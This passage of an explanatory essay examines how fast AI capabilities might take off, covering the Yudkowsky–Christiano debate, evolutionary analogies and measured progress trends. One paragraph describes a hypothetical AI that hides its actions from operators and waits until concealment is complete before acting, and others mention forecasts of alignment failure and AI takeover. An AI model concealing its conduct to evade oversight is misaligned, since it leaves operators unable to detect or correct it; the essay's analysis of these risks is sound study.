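4. AI developers, by contrast, aim at usefulness all the time.
5. So the usefulness of AI should rise fairly smoothly.

He gives two reasons for the second premise. First, selection doesn't favor skills because they will matter to an animal's distant descendants. Second, selection acts mostly on individuals, but intelligence benefits a group far more than any one member. An individual gains very little by passing knowledge on.

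Christiano also points out that even a doubtful explanation limits how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose you first give a 20 per cent chance to the view that intelligence comes in jumps, and that on this view humans were certain to show one. On the opposite view, humans would still show a jump if his story about selection is right. If you gave that story a 50 per cent chance beforehand, the jump is at most twice as likely on the first view as on the second. The odds of the first view then rise from 1:4 to at most 1:2, a 33 per cent chance. If you gave the story only a 10 per cent chance, the odds could rise tenfold, giving a 71 per cent chance. The result therefore depends heavily on how plausible the story was before anyone used it to explain humans. Yudkowsky thinks that theories which explain away the few awkward cases usually deserve a low starting probability.

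Some of the evidence fits Christiano's view, since hominin brains grew slowly, with no sign that a single change caused most of the growth. But changing selection doesn't explain when human power took off. Toolmakers apparently depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, so selection had probably been favouring good cultural learners for more than 20,000 generations before anyone farmed. Human power grew at the end of that period, when brains were hardly changing.

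The step from premise 4 to premise 5 is also open to doubt, because steady selection pressure doesn't guarantee steady progress. Lenski's bacteria were always under selection for faster growth, yet the one population that evolved to live on citrate did so abruptly, after about 33,000 generations. Developers do have an advantage over bacteria, since they can notice an unused resource and work towards using it.

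### Yudkowsky's rejoinder

In the 2021 exchange Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's explanation leaves out the most surprising part of the human case:

1. Selection did not favour nuclear engineering in humans either. It favoured chipping hand-axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people.
2. The resulting brain could nevertheless learn nuclear engineering, along with chemistry, metallurgy and much else.
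3. So selection on a few tasks produced ability in a great many others, all together.
4. Developers who aim at usefulness could get a similar windfall.

This seems too strongly worded in places, but the main point is good. A shift in selection could explain why hominins became better toolmakers.

 It does not explain why the same brains could later do chemistry, which nothing in hominin life rewarded.

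How much of humans' general intelligence was a by-product depends on what selection rewarded. In Pinker's account, hunters applied old reasoning to unfamiliar animals and materials. If that often helped them survive and reproduce, selection favoured some generality directly and built it up over time. There is also little evidence that human mental abilities appeared all at once, and the number of steps in stone toolmaking rose over hundreds of thousands of years. A single capacity may underlie all these abilities, but that does not imply that they evolved at any particular speed.

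Yudkowsky concedes part of Christiano's case. He agrees that generality should grow at least somewhat differently when developers are trying for it, since nobody was selecting apes for general usefulness. He thought GPT-3, a 2020 language model, already showed this, because it could handle a wide variety of written tasks without being, in his view, as deeply general as a chimpanzee.

If the ability to learn anything is so valuable, Christiano expects developers to give up speed and economy to get it early, so the first systems that have it should be weak overall. Yudkowsky finds that plausible but doubts that such a system would stay weak for long, because unlike the first general hominins, it could do exact arithmetic, read its own code and be made a hundred times larger by buying more processors.

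### Thresholds and crossing points

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison for AI that improves AI is a nuclear reactor. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and the reaction depends on the average number of further splits that each one causes. If that average is 0.999, a single split leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 the reaction can grow without limit. The reactor just before the first one that worked was only slightly worse, but it produced far less power. Yudkowsky expects a small improvement in self-improving AI to make a similarly large difference.

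The same arithmetic applies to a skill passed from teacher to pupil, and the model of cultural accumulation has a similar threshold. But in that model, a population just past the threshold takes about 17,000 years to double its stock of skills. A reactor can run away quickly because each round of fission takes a tiny fraction of a second. To forecast how fast an AI would improve itself, we would need to know how long each round of improvement takes, as well as whether the AI has passed the threshold.

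Christiano's picture starts from that speed. At first AI adds a little to the work of human researchers, and it overtakes them when it is about as fast as they are. If AI's abilities then take 12 months to double, the next doublings might take 6 months, 3 months and so on. All the doublings together would take 24 months, so even his gradual takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. He compares predicting a sudden takeoff to predicting that cultural evolution was infinitely fast from the start. The obvious guess, in his view, is that it overtook genetic evolution when the two were equally fast.

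Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history that moment was supposed to have happened. Nobody can date it, but the tool record fits a slow start. It is hard to find anything in that record that resembles a reactor going critical, so on this point the human case favours Christiano.

### Would developers overlook something simple?

Even if Christiano is right that evolution left simple improvements unused, his conclusion about AI also requires that developers will not do the same. The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and gave probabilities that he called very rough. He put a 50 per cent chance on there being simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance on humans continually pursuing all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs.

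Ngo then asked why other species lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and divided his credence among three explanations:

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is of little use without better general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly once those skills exist |
| Selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Christiano's explanation may be right |
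| It is too complex to evolve without those skills | 15% | New skills could come quickly once others are in place |

He puts slightly more than half of his credence on explanations that make a fast takeoff more likely. He relies on Lewis and Laland's work on copying fidelity for the first explanation. One objection he raises to the second is that animals help each other in other ways, often starting with relatives, so it would be odd if the same route had never led to useful teaching. He still gives the second explanation the most weight, because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection turning chimpanzees into much better cultural learners.

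*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a comment on Ngo's essay, objects that such changes must have existed, because otherwise humans could have evolved only through extraordinary luck. That is correct if "simple" covers hundreds of small mutations over millions of years, but less obvious if it means a change a developer could make in an afternoon. The commenter thinks the important question is whether people would fail to find the changes.

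Researchers have missed things before. Ngo cites how the field dismissed neural networks, the basis of nearly all modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for an ape.

Overlooking an idea could have larger consequences in AI than in most technologies. One reason is that computing power keeps growing while the idea remains undiscovered. If the idea only replaces some computing power, that growth will make up for its absence. But suppose the idea doubles whatever the available computing power can achieve. If researchers find it after computing power has made their systems ten times as capable, the jump will be ten times as large as it would have been at the start. Ngo suspects that AI research has been moving from the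 first situation towards the second.

Developers also don't design a neural network's inner workings. They set a goal, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it does better. Developers who reward whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks are in a position rather like evolution's. Ngo notes one difference that favours smooth progress. An AI can earn money with only some of the skills a job requires, because people can do the rest, while a wild animal has to do everything for itself.

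Christiano responds to the worry about oversights by arguing that heavy investment makes them less likely, because sudden advances come mostly where few people have tried. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, came soon after work on Go had moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He expected developers to have spent trillions of dollars on AI before it became dangerous, which would leave few easy gains. He would also expect any system that could improve itself explosively in a day to be preceded, years earlier, by one that could do so in a month. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

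Yudkowsky replied that the money may be going to the wrong research. The Wright brothers' aeroplane cost almost nothing compared with the world's spending on transport, and the first atomic reactor was a small part of military research. A trillion dollars spent on AI in general might leave one unusual line of research almost unfunded. How often important inventions come from such neglected research is an empirical question, and both men argued it from a handful of examples.

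### Pope's bottleneck

A later version of the argument for a jump is called the sharp left turn. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well far outside the conditions of their training, as humans did and chimpanzees didn't. He also predicts that whatever kept them aligned with their developers' wishes will fail at the same time.

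Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, has a different explanation from Christiano's for why the human case does not carry over:

1. Brains learn far faster than genes change.
2. In other animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies.
3. Human culture passes some of it on, so learning could build up across generations, and progress became enormously faster.
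4. AI developers already put most of their computing power into learning, and they keep the results.
5. So AI has no comparable reserve of wasted learning to release.

Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while genes update once. If only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns enters its culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The figure is only an illustration, since an update to a brain is very different from a round of selection across a population. But the gap would still matter even if it were much smaller.

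Developers usually train each large model from scratch, which seems to discard what earlier models learned, as happens when a generation dies. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 per cent of the latest one's total, so reusing their training would save little. Developers have also tried systems in which one learning process designs another. One such method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one, whereas the ratio in evolution was in the billions. Later researchers got about the same performance from that method after removing nearly all of the inner process.

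Pope still does not rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once AI contributes more than humans do, or AI systems could collect new training data for themselves. He expects either to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

Critics dispute the second premise. Other animals do pass on some of what they learn, as nut-cracking chimpanzees do, and parents also affect their young through conditions in the womb, the microbes they hand on and the places they build. Monkeys also have brain cells that respond both when they perform an action and when they watch another monkey perform it. If closing the bottleneck could speed up progress 100,000-fold, it is puzzling that no other lineage with these capacities closed it. Perhaps early hominins could already pass on plenty but lacked some particular habit or discovery that made it worth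 doing. If so, the human jump began with a chance discovery, and a similar one could surprise AI developers.

Pope's premise still holds if we restate it. Beaver dams and nut-cracking last for generations but show little sign of getting better, so other animals mostly lack accumulation, the build-up of improvements over generations. But the restated premise no longer explains what started accumulation in humans. Better copying, larger populations, language and open-ended imagination are all still candidates. Pope's conclusion is conditional on our understanding the mechanism, and so far we understand it only in outline.

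His title also claims too much. If human abilities had risen steadily for millions of years, everyone would have counted that as evidence against jumps in AI, so the actual history must count at least slightly in favour of them. The effect may be small, by Christiano's calculation, but it can't be zero unless we were already certain that the cause is absent from AI.

There is some reason to think a similar cause was present in AI when Pope wrote. A chatbot that worked something out in one conversation had usually lost it by the next, much as an animal's discoveries die with it, but developers could save the results and train later models on them. AI that does research for other AI is also fairly similar to people teaching people. These are the two routes to a fast takeoff that Pope himself allows, so the disagreement is partly about how large the gain would be.

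### What corresponds to what

Soares and Pope both discuss a comparison in which training an AI plays the part of evolution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, prefers to compare training with a single lifetime. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he matches the human genome with the computer code that sets up and trains a model. The two comparisons give different counterparts for almost everything:

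| In humans | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime | Where both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | The trained model's weights | The code for the model and its training | Weights can store facts from books, and people can rewrite code on purpose |
| Learning in a lifetime | What the model works out in use | Training | Developers can copy a trained model exactly, but nobody can copy an adult's brain |
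| Culture | Results that models save for one another | Data for training the next model | AI starts with a library that humans wrote |

What we should watch for depends on which comparison we choose. If training is like evolution, an AI could start to pull ahead in the middle of a training run, as its weights reach some counterpart of the human brain. If training is like a lifetime, hominin evolution corresponds to researchers finding a better learning method, and farming and science correspond to what trained AIs later do together. Neither comparison is good enough to support a forecast by itself. The mismatch in the last row may be the most serious, because the first hominins with culture had no existing writing to learn from, as AIs do.

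Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. People have to produce ideas and pass them on, but they also have to pick out the good ones and build on them. In his example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. They need no new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. A chess program can improve by itself in a similar way, because the rules determine who has won. Law and military strategy have no comparable rules for determining which ideas are good, so an AI that could judge ideas in any field would have an ability that high-fidelity copying doesn't provide.

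Byrnes illustrates the result with a story about Ev, a goddess who designs humans 100,000 years ago to leave as many descendants as possible. She tests them in the Africa of that time, then returns in 2025 to find contraception and video games, although human brains have barely changed. Byrnes expects that she would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years, and he takes this to show that the human rise was more than the one-off removal of a bottleneck.

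### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes's own argument for a jump, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), relies less on the difference between humans and chimpanzees than Yudkowsky's does:

1. The design of the human brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much of it evolved after the split from chimpanzees.
2. That one design, without modification, produced farming, computers and rockets.
3. So there is a fairly simple way of learning that can do all of this.
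4. Large language models, which learn mostly by imitating human text, don't use it.
5. Once researchers have found it and got it to do anything impressive, it will take little more work to reach superintelligence.

He uses "little" to mean perhaps 30 person-years of research at most, over no more than two years. He thinks one gaming computer's graphics processor might be enough for the training. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems do the equivalent of millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

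The usual objection is that with so much money at stake, someone would have found such a method already. Byrnes replies that a long delay doesn't prove that the answer is complicated, and points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that nobody had solved despite a long-standing million-dollar prize.

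A comment on *Foom and doom 1* objects to the fifth step instead. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed many years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. The brain also looks more complicated than a language model. This is a good objection, because a short recipe can take a long time to perfect, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to adjust animal brains before the first ape.

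Byrnes asks people who expect a smooth takeoff to say what would hold progress back once AI is clearly on the way to human level. Lack of knowledge was part of what held humans back. The brain was ready at least 100,000 years ago, but people could not build rockets until enough knowledge had accumulated, so his second premise creates a difficulty for his fifth. He would presumably say that AI can think faster than people, share what it learns more easily, and skip rediscovering farming. Those are reasons to expect AI to progress faster than humans did, but they come from computing rather than human evolution.

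His fourth premise has also become harder to defend. When he wrote about the sharp left turn in early 2025, he could say that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own, though he warned that this might soon change. He expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. He may still be right that some other method would be far more efficient. In a note added in July 2026, he maintained that the long run of small improvements to language models is a poor guide to how a more brain-like system would develop.

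### Which output, and on which clock

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Historians could count how often a neglected part of a large field has produced a major invention, and archaeologists may yet narrow down when culture began to accumulate. AI laboratories know how much of their research AI is doing. But words like "vast", "smooth" and "at once" have no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure, and Yudkowsky and Christiano chose different ones.

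Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with 3 or 4 per cent at the time of the exchange. Yudkowsky expected output to stay near its trend until the end, because regulation limits how fast anyone can put a new technology to use. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but selling it takes far longer. On his view, AI's abilities could improve steadily for years with almost no effect on economic statistics, and then everything would change at once.

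The same ability can seem to develop gradually or suddenly depending on what we record. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act without its operators knowing. If it can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing, it has good reason to wait, but if it can hide everything, it may act. An improvement of a few percentage points in concealment can therefore change its behaviour completely. Someone who tested this skill every week would report gradual improvement, while someone who watched only for harmful acts would see nothing until a catastrophe.

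This may be why Yudkowsky and Christiano found it so hard to agree on a bet. Yudkowsky said that a year of 10 per cent economic growth, clearly due to AI, would sound much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. He could name few observations that would support his own forecast more than a few months before the end of the world.

How we convert evolutionary time into AI research time makes even more difference. AI research is about 70 years old. If we scale the four billion years of life on Earth to those 70 years, the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees become about six weeks. If we scale only the roughly 600 million years since the first animals, the same seven million years become ten months. We could also measure AI research by the computing power it has used. If that quadruples every year, AI research used the last 0.2 per cent or so of the total, which is the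 human share of life's history, in about half a day.

Yudkowsky converts the last 10,000 years of human history into roughly a month of AI development. If the scale started at the origin of life, the same 10,000 years would become an hour and a half. Nothing in biology favours one conversion over the other, so we can't use the human case alone to forecast how many weeks or years AI development would take.

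## What measured AI progress shows

Christiano claims that whatever a process optimises improves gradually, while other abilities may change abruptly. We can check this using AI because its developers choose what to reward and keep records. Hominins are a poor test because nobody knows exactly what selection rewarded in them.

The simplest case is the training of language models, which optimises them to reduce their error in predicting the next piece of text. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that this error falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and weights. But people want chatbots to do sums or fix programs, and this stage of training rewards those abilities only as far as they improve prediction.

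### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, including arithmetic, models did little better than guessing over a wide range of sizes and then improved steeply as they got larger, which nobody would have forecast from the small models alone.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An addition test that gives no credit unless every digit is right hides the progress of a model that has begun to get three digits out of four. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. Schaeffer's team also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them more strictly.

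Scoring probably doesn't explain every sudden jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests, even with more forgiving scoring, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value. Harsh scoring is also often appropriate, because a bank can't use a balance with one wrong digit and a hominin got no food from prey it nearly caught.

### Small gains over a long task

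Long tasks can be harsh tests too. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is p⁵⁰, which goes from 0.5 per cent to 60 per cent as p rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The table shows how this chance changes for a model whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on 5 steps | On 50 steps | On 500 steps |
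|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| 1 | 5% | 77% | 8% | about 0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 88% | 28% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 97% | 73% | 4% |

Someone who gave the model only 50-step jobs would see it go from useless to fairly dependable in four years, while someone who gave it 500-step jobs would see almost no improvement, even though the error rate fell at the same steady pace throughout. The length of job the model finishes half the time roughly doubled each year, from about 7 steps to about 110. In real work, a mistake usually does less damage, because a worker can notice it and go back.

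### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of software and reasoning tasks and then gave the tasks to AI. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

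Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports a very similar trend for horizons at 80 per cent success instead of 50. We would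 expect this if long tasks behaved like chains of steps, because in that model the 80 per cent horizon is always about a third as long as the 50 per cent horizon.

Models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

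### Crashing waves and rising tides

Even if horizons grow tenfold a year, how suddenly AI learns to do each job depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured this for office work and other jobs with a written part. The MIT team took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what workers do and had a language model write realistic examples of them. 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered these examples. People with experience of each job rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager could accept the answer without edits.

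About 60 per cent of more than 60,000 ratings were 7 or higher. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60 per cent to just over 70 per cent between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved about as much on long tasks as on short ones.

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve as METR had:

ln(success rate ÷ failure rate) = α + β log₁₀T

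T is the time a person needs to do the task. The left side is the log-odds of success, and the slope β is how much the log-odds change when a task gets ten times as long. As models improve, α rises. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27 in their own data and −1.08 in METR's 2025 data. The table shows what each slope implies for a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, and includes the chain of steps for comparison.

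| | Slope | Success on 6-minute tasks | On 1-hour tasks | On 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's workplace tasks | −0.27 | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| METR's tasks | −1.08 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Chain with no recovery from mistakes | −3.2 at the midpoint | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |

When the slope is steep, a model does nearly all the shorter tasks and hardly any of the longer ones. As models improve, the boundary moves to longer tasks, so they go quickly from nearly always failing a given task to nearly always completing it. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. When the slope is shallow, a model is middling at tasks of every length and improves at all of them together, like a rising tide.

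For the success rate on a task to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, its log-odds must rise by 4.4. With METR's slope and a horizon that grows tenfold a year, the log-odds rise by about 1.1 a year, so this takes about four years. In the MIT data they rise by about 0.36 a year, so it takes about twelve years. Yet the MIT data give a shorter doubling time for task length, 2.7 months against METR's 3.6. When success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, a slight improvement greatly increases the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

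An estimate of four years may be too long for METR's tasks. The models that Kwa and colleagues described almost always succeeded on short tasks, but succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time on tasks sixty times as long. A horizon that grows tenfold a year would grow sixtyfold in under two years.

### Why the two studies differ

Mertens and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the difference in slope. METR's data include tasks of a few seconds that nearly every model can do, but leaving out the shortest ones changes METR's slope only to −0.99. Workers may misjudge how long their tasks take, which would flatten their curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks tend to have definite answers, while a worker can write an acceptable memo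 in many ways.

The subject of the work can't be the main reason, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in the MIT data is −0.29, close to the average. The format may matter more. Every example had to include all the necessary information, and the models answered in at most 700 words, without opening a file or running a program. A rater reading a plausible page of text may also miss the kind of mistake that makes a program crash.

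OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for real work with fewer of these limits. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a slope of about −1.5, steeper than METR's. At that pace, the success rate on a task would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in two to two and a half years. This rough calculation uses only two groups of tasks, but it suggests that progress on real work can also look something like a crashing wave.

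Another problem is that a shallow slope can occur even if AI learns each task suddenly. If AI learned each task in a single week, but those weeks were scattered over ten years and unrelated to how long the tasks take people, the slope would be zero and the average would rise smoothly, yet AI would still take every worker by surprise. To check for this, researchers would have to give the same tasks to many successive models, but the MIT study gave each example to only five of its 41 models. The study is good evidence that AI did not learn a large share of workplace tasks all at once, but weaker evidence about how suddenly it learned any particular task.

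### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores about 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though the early data are uncertain. METR's time horizons also began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

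Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. For the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. They started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Some steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the break may be less sharp than the two lines suggest.

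The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model for getting it right.

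Progress was smooth both before and after 2024, but it was faster afterwards, at 15 points a year instead of 8. Reasoning models also started at a higher level, which looks like a small jump. The basic idea behind them is fairly simple and helped with many kinds of problem, so it resembles the powerful but overlooked changes that Ngo worried about, though its effect was modest by comparison. After two years at the faster rate, the best models were 14 points above the old trend, which is less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

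The WeirdML results fit Christiano's account, because progress sped up on the abilities that developers rewarded but kept its old pace on this less rewarded one. We shouldn't make too much of the doubling itself, since a point on the index has no natural size and combining the tests differently might give a different ratio.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Both Yudkowsky and Christiano expect AI progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published measurements of this in a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives the main figures. An internal index built from 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, 30 per cent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the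 company attributed to more investment and computing power. AI wrote over 75 per cent of the company's production code, but people had to correct or steer about 88 per cent of changes.

The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Google had released more models by then and the result could neither confirm nor rule out a 30 per cent speed-up. Still, the measurements are better evidence than an interview. In October, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement (Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*).

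METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

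Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that all such indexes exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's figures support him on the level of ability. In October its agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50 per cent horizon for that work was probably under three hours, far below the 27 hours METR measured on its own tasks. Naam adds that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

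### Evolution with a chosen goal

Some developers use selection literally. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of computer programs. A language model proposes changes to the more successful ones, an automatic test scores the new versions, and those with high scores become parents in later rounds. The language model has learned from a lot of code, so it can suggest changes that are likely to work, whereas mutations in nature are blind. The designers also decide what the test rewards, as the Avida researchers did.

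Google says that AlphaEvolve improved a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, and that this cut the model's training time by about 1 per cent (Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*). If so, the routine had taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. Small shares like this may be one reason why broad measures of AI progress look smooth. They depend on hundreds of components, so a large jump in one makes little difference to the total.

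A related system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, applies selection to AI agents that rewrite their own code. Jenny Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that its best agent's score on a software-repair test rose from 20 to 50 per cent, although the language model inside the agent stayed the same. The system keeps an archive that includes weaker agents, and some of these were ancestors of the best one. A designer can store a poor version for as long as necessary, whereas a hominin lineage that entered a fitness valley had to survive there.

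Google DeepMind researchers have also presented Dream-RSI, in which agents build simulators from records of earlier searches. The agents can then test thousands of search strategies without repeating expensive experiments.

Systems like AlphaEvolve provide little evidence about whether selection on a few tasks produces general intelligence. AlphaEvolve can make a routine faster, but the routine doesn't gain any other abilities. The general ability is in the language model that generates the changes, and that ability came mostly from training to predict text.

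### Which predictions have held up

Language models support Yudkowsky's expectation that training on one thing would produce ability in many others. They learned to predict text and became able to program, translate and do mathematics. His description of the human case would suggest that these abilities arrived together, but they did not. They are uneven even across AI research tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

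Christiano has better predicted the overall course of progress. Broad measures have mostly stayed close to straight lines, apart from the change of speed in 2024, and AI began by adding a little to human research, as he expected. He also predicted enormous spending before AI became dangerous. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

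He remains worried even though progress has been gradual. In a November 2026 interview, he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The prediction is consistent with his earlier view, since a series of ever shorter doublings looks slow until near the end.

Much of this evidence fits both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts, because Yudkowsky also thought that abilities might improve steadily for years. They disagree mainly about what happens after that. World output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one, so Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff remains untested. So does Byrnes's prediction that a different, more brain-like way of learning would need little further work to reach superintelligence.

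No one has publicly documented an AI that improves itself without substantial human help, so we don't know whether such a system would behave like Yudkowsky's reactor. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use their models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.
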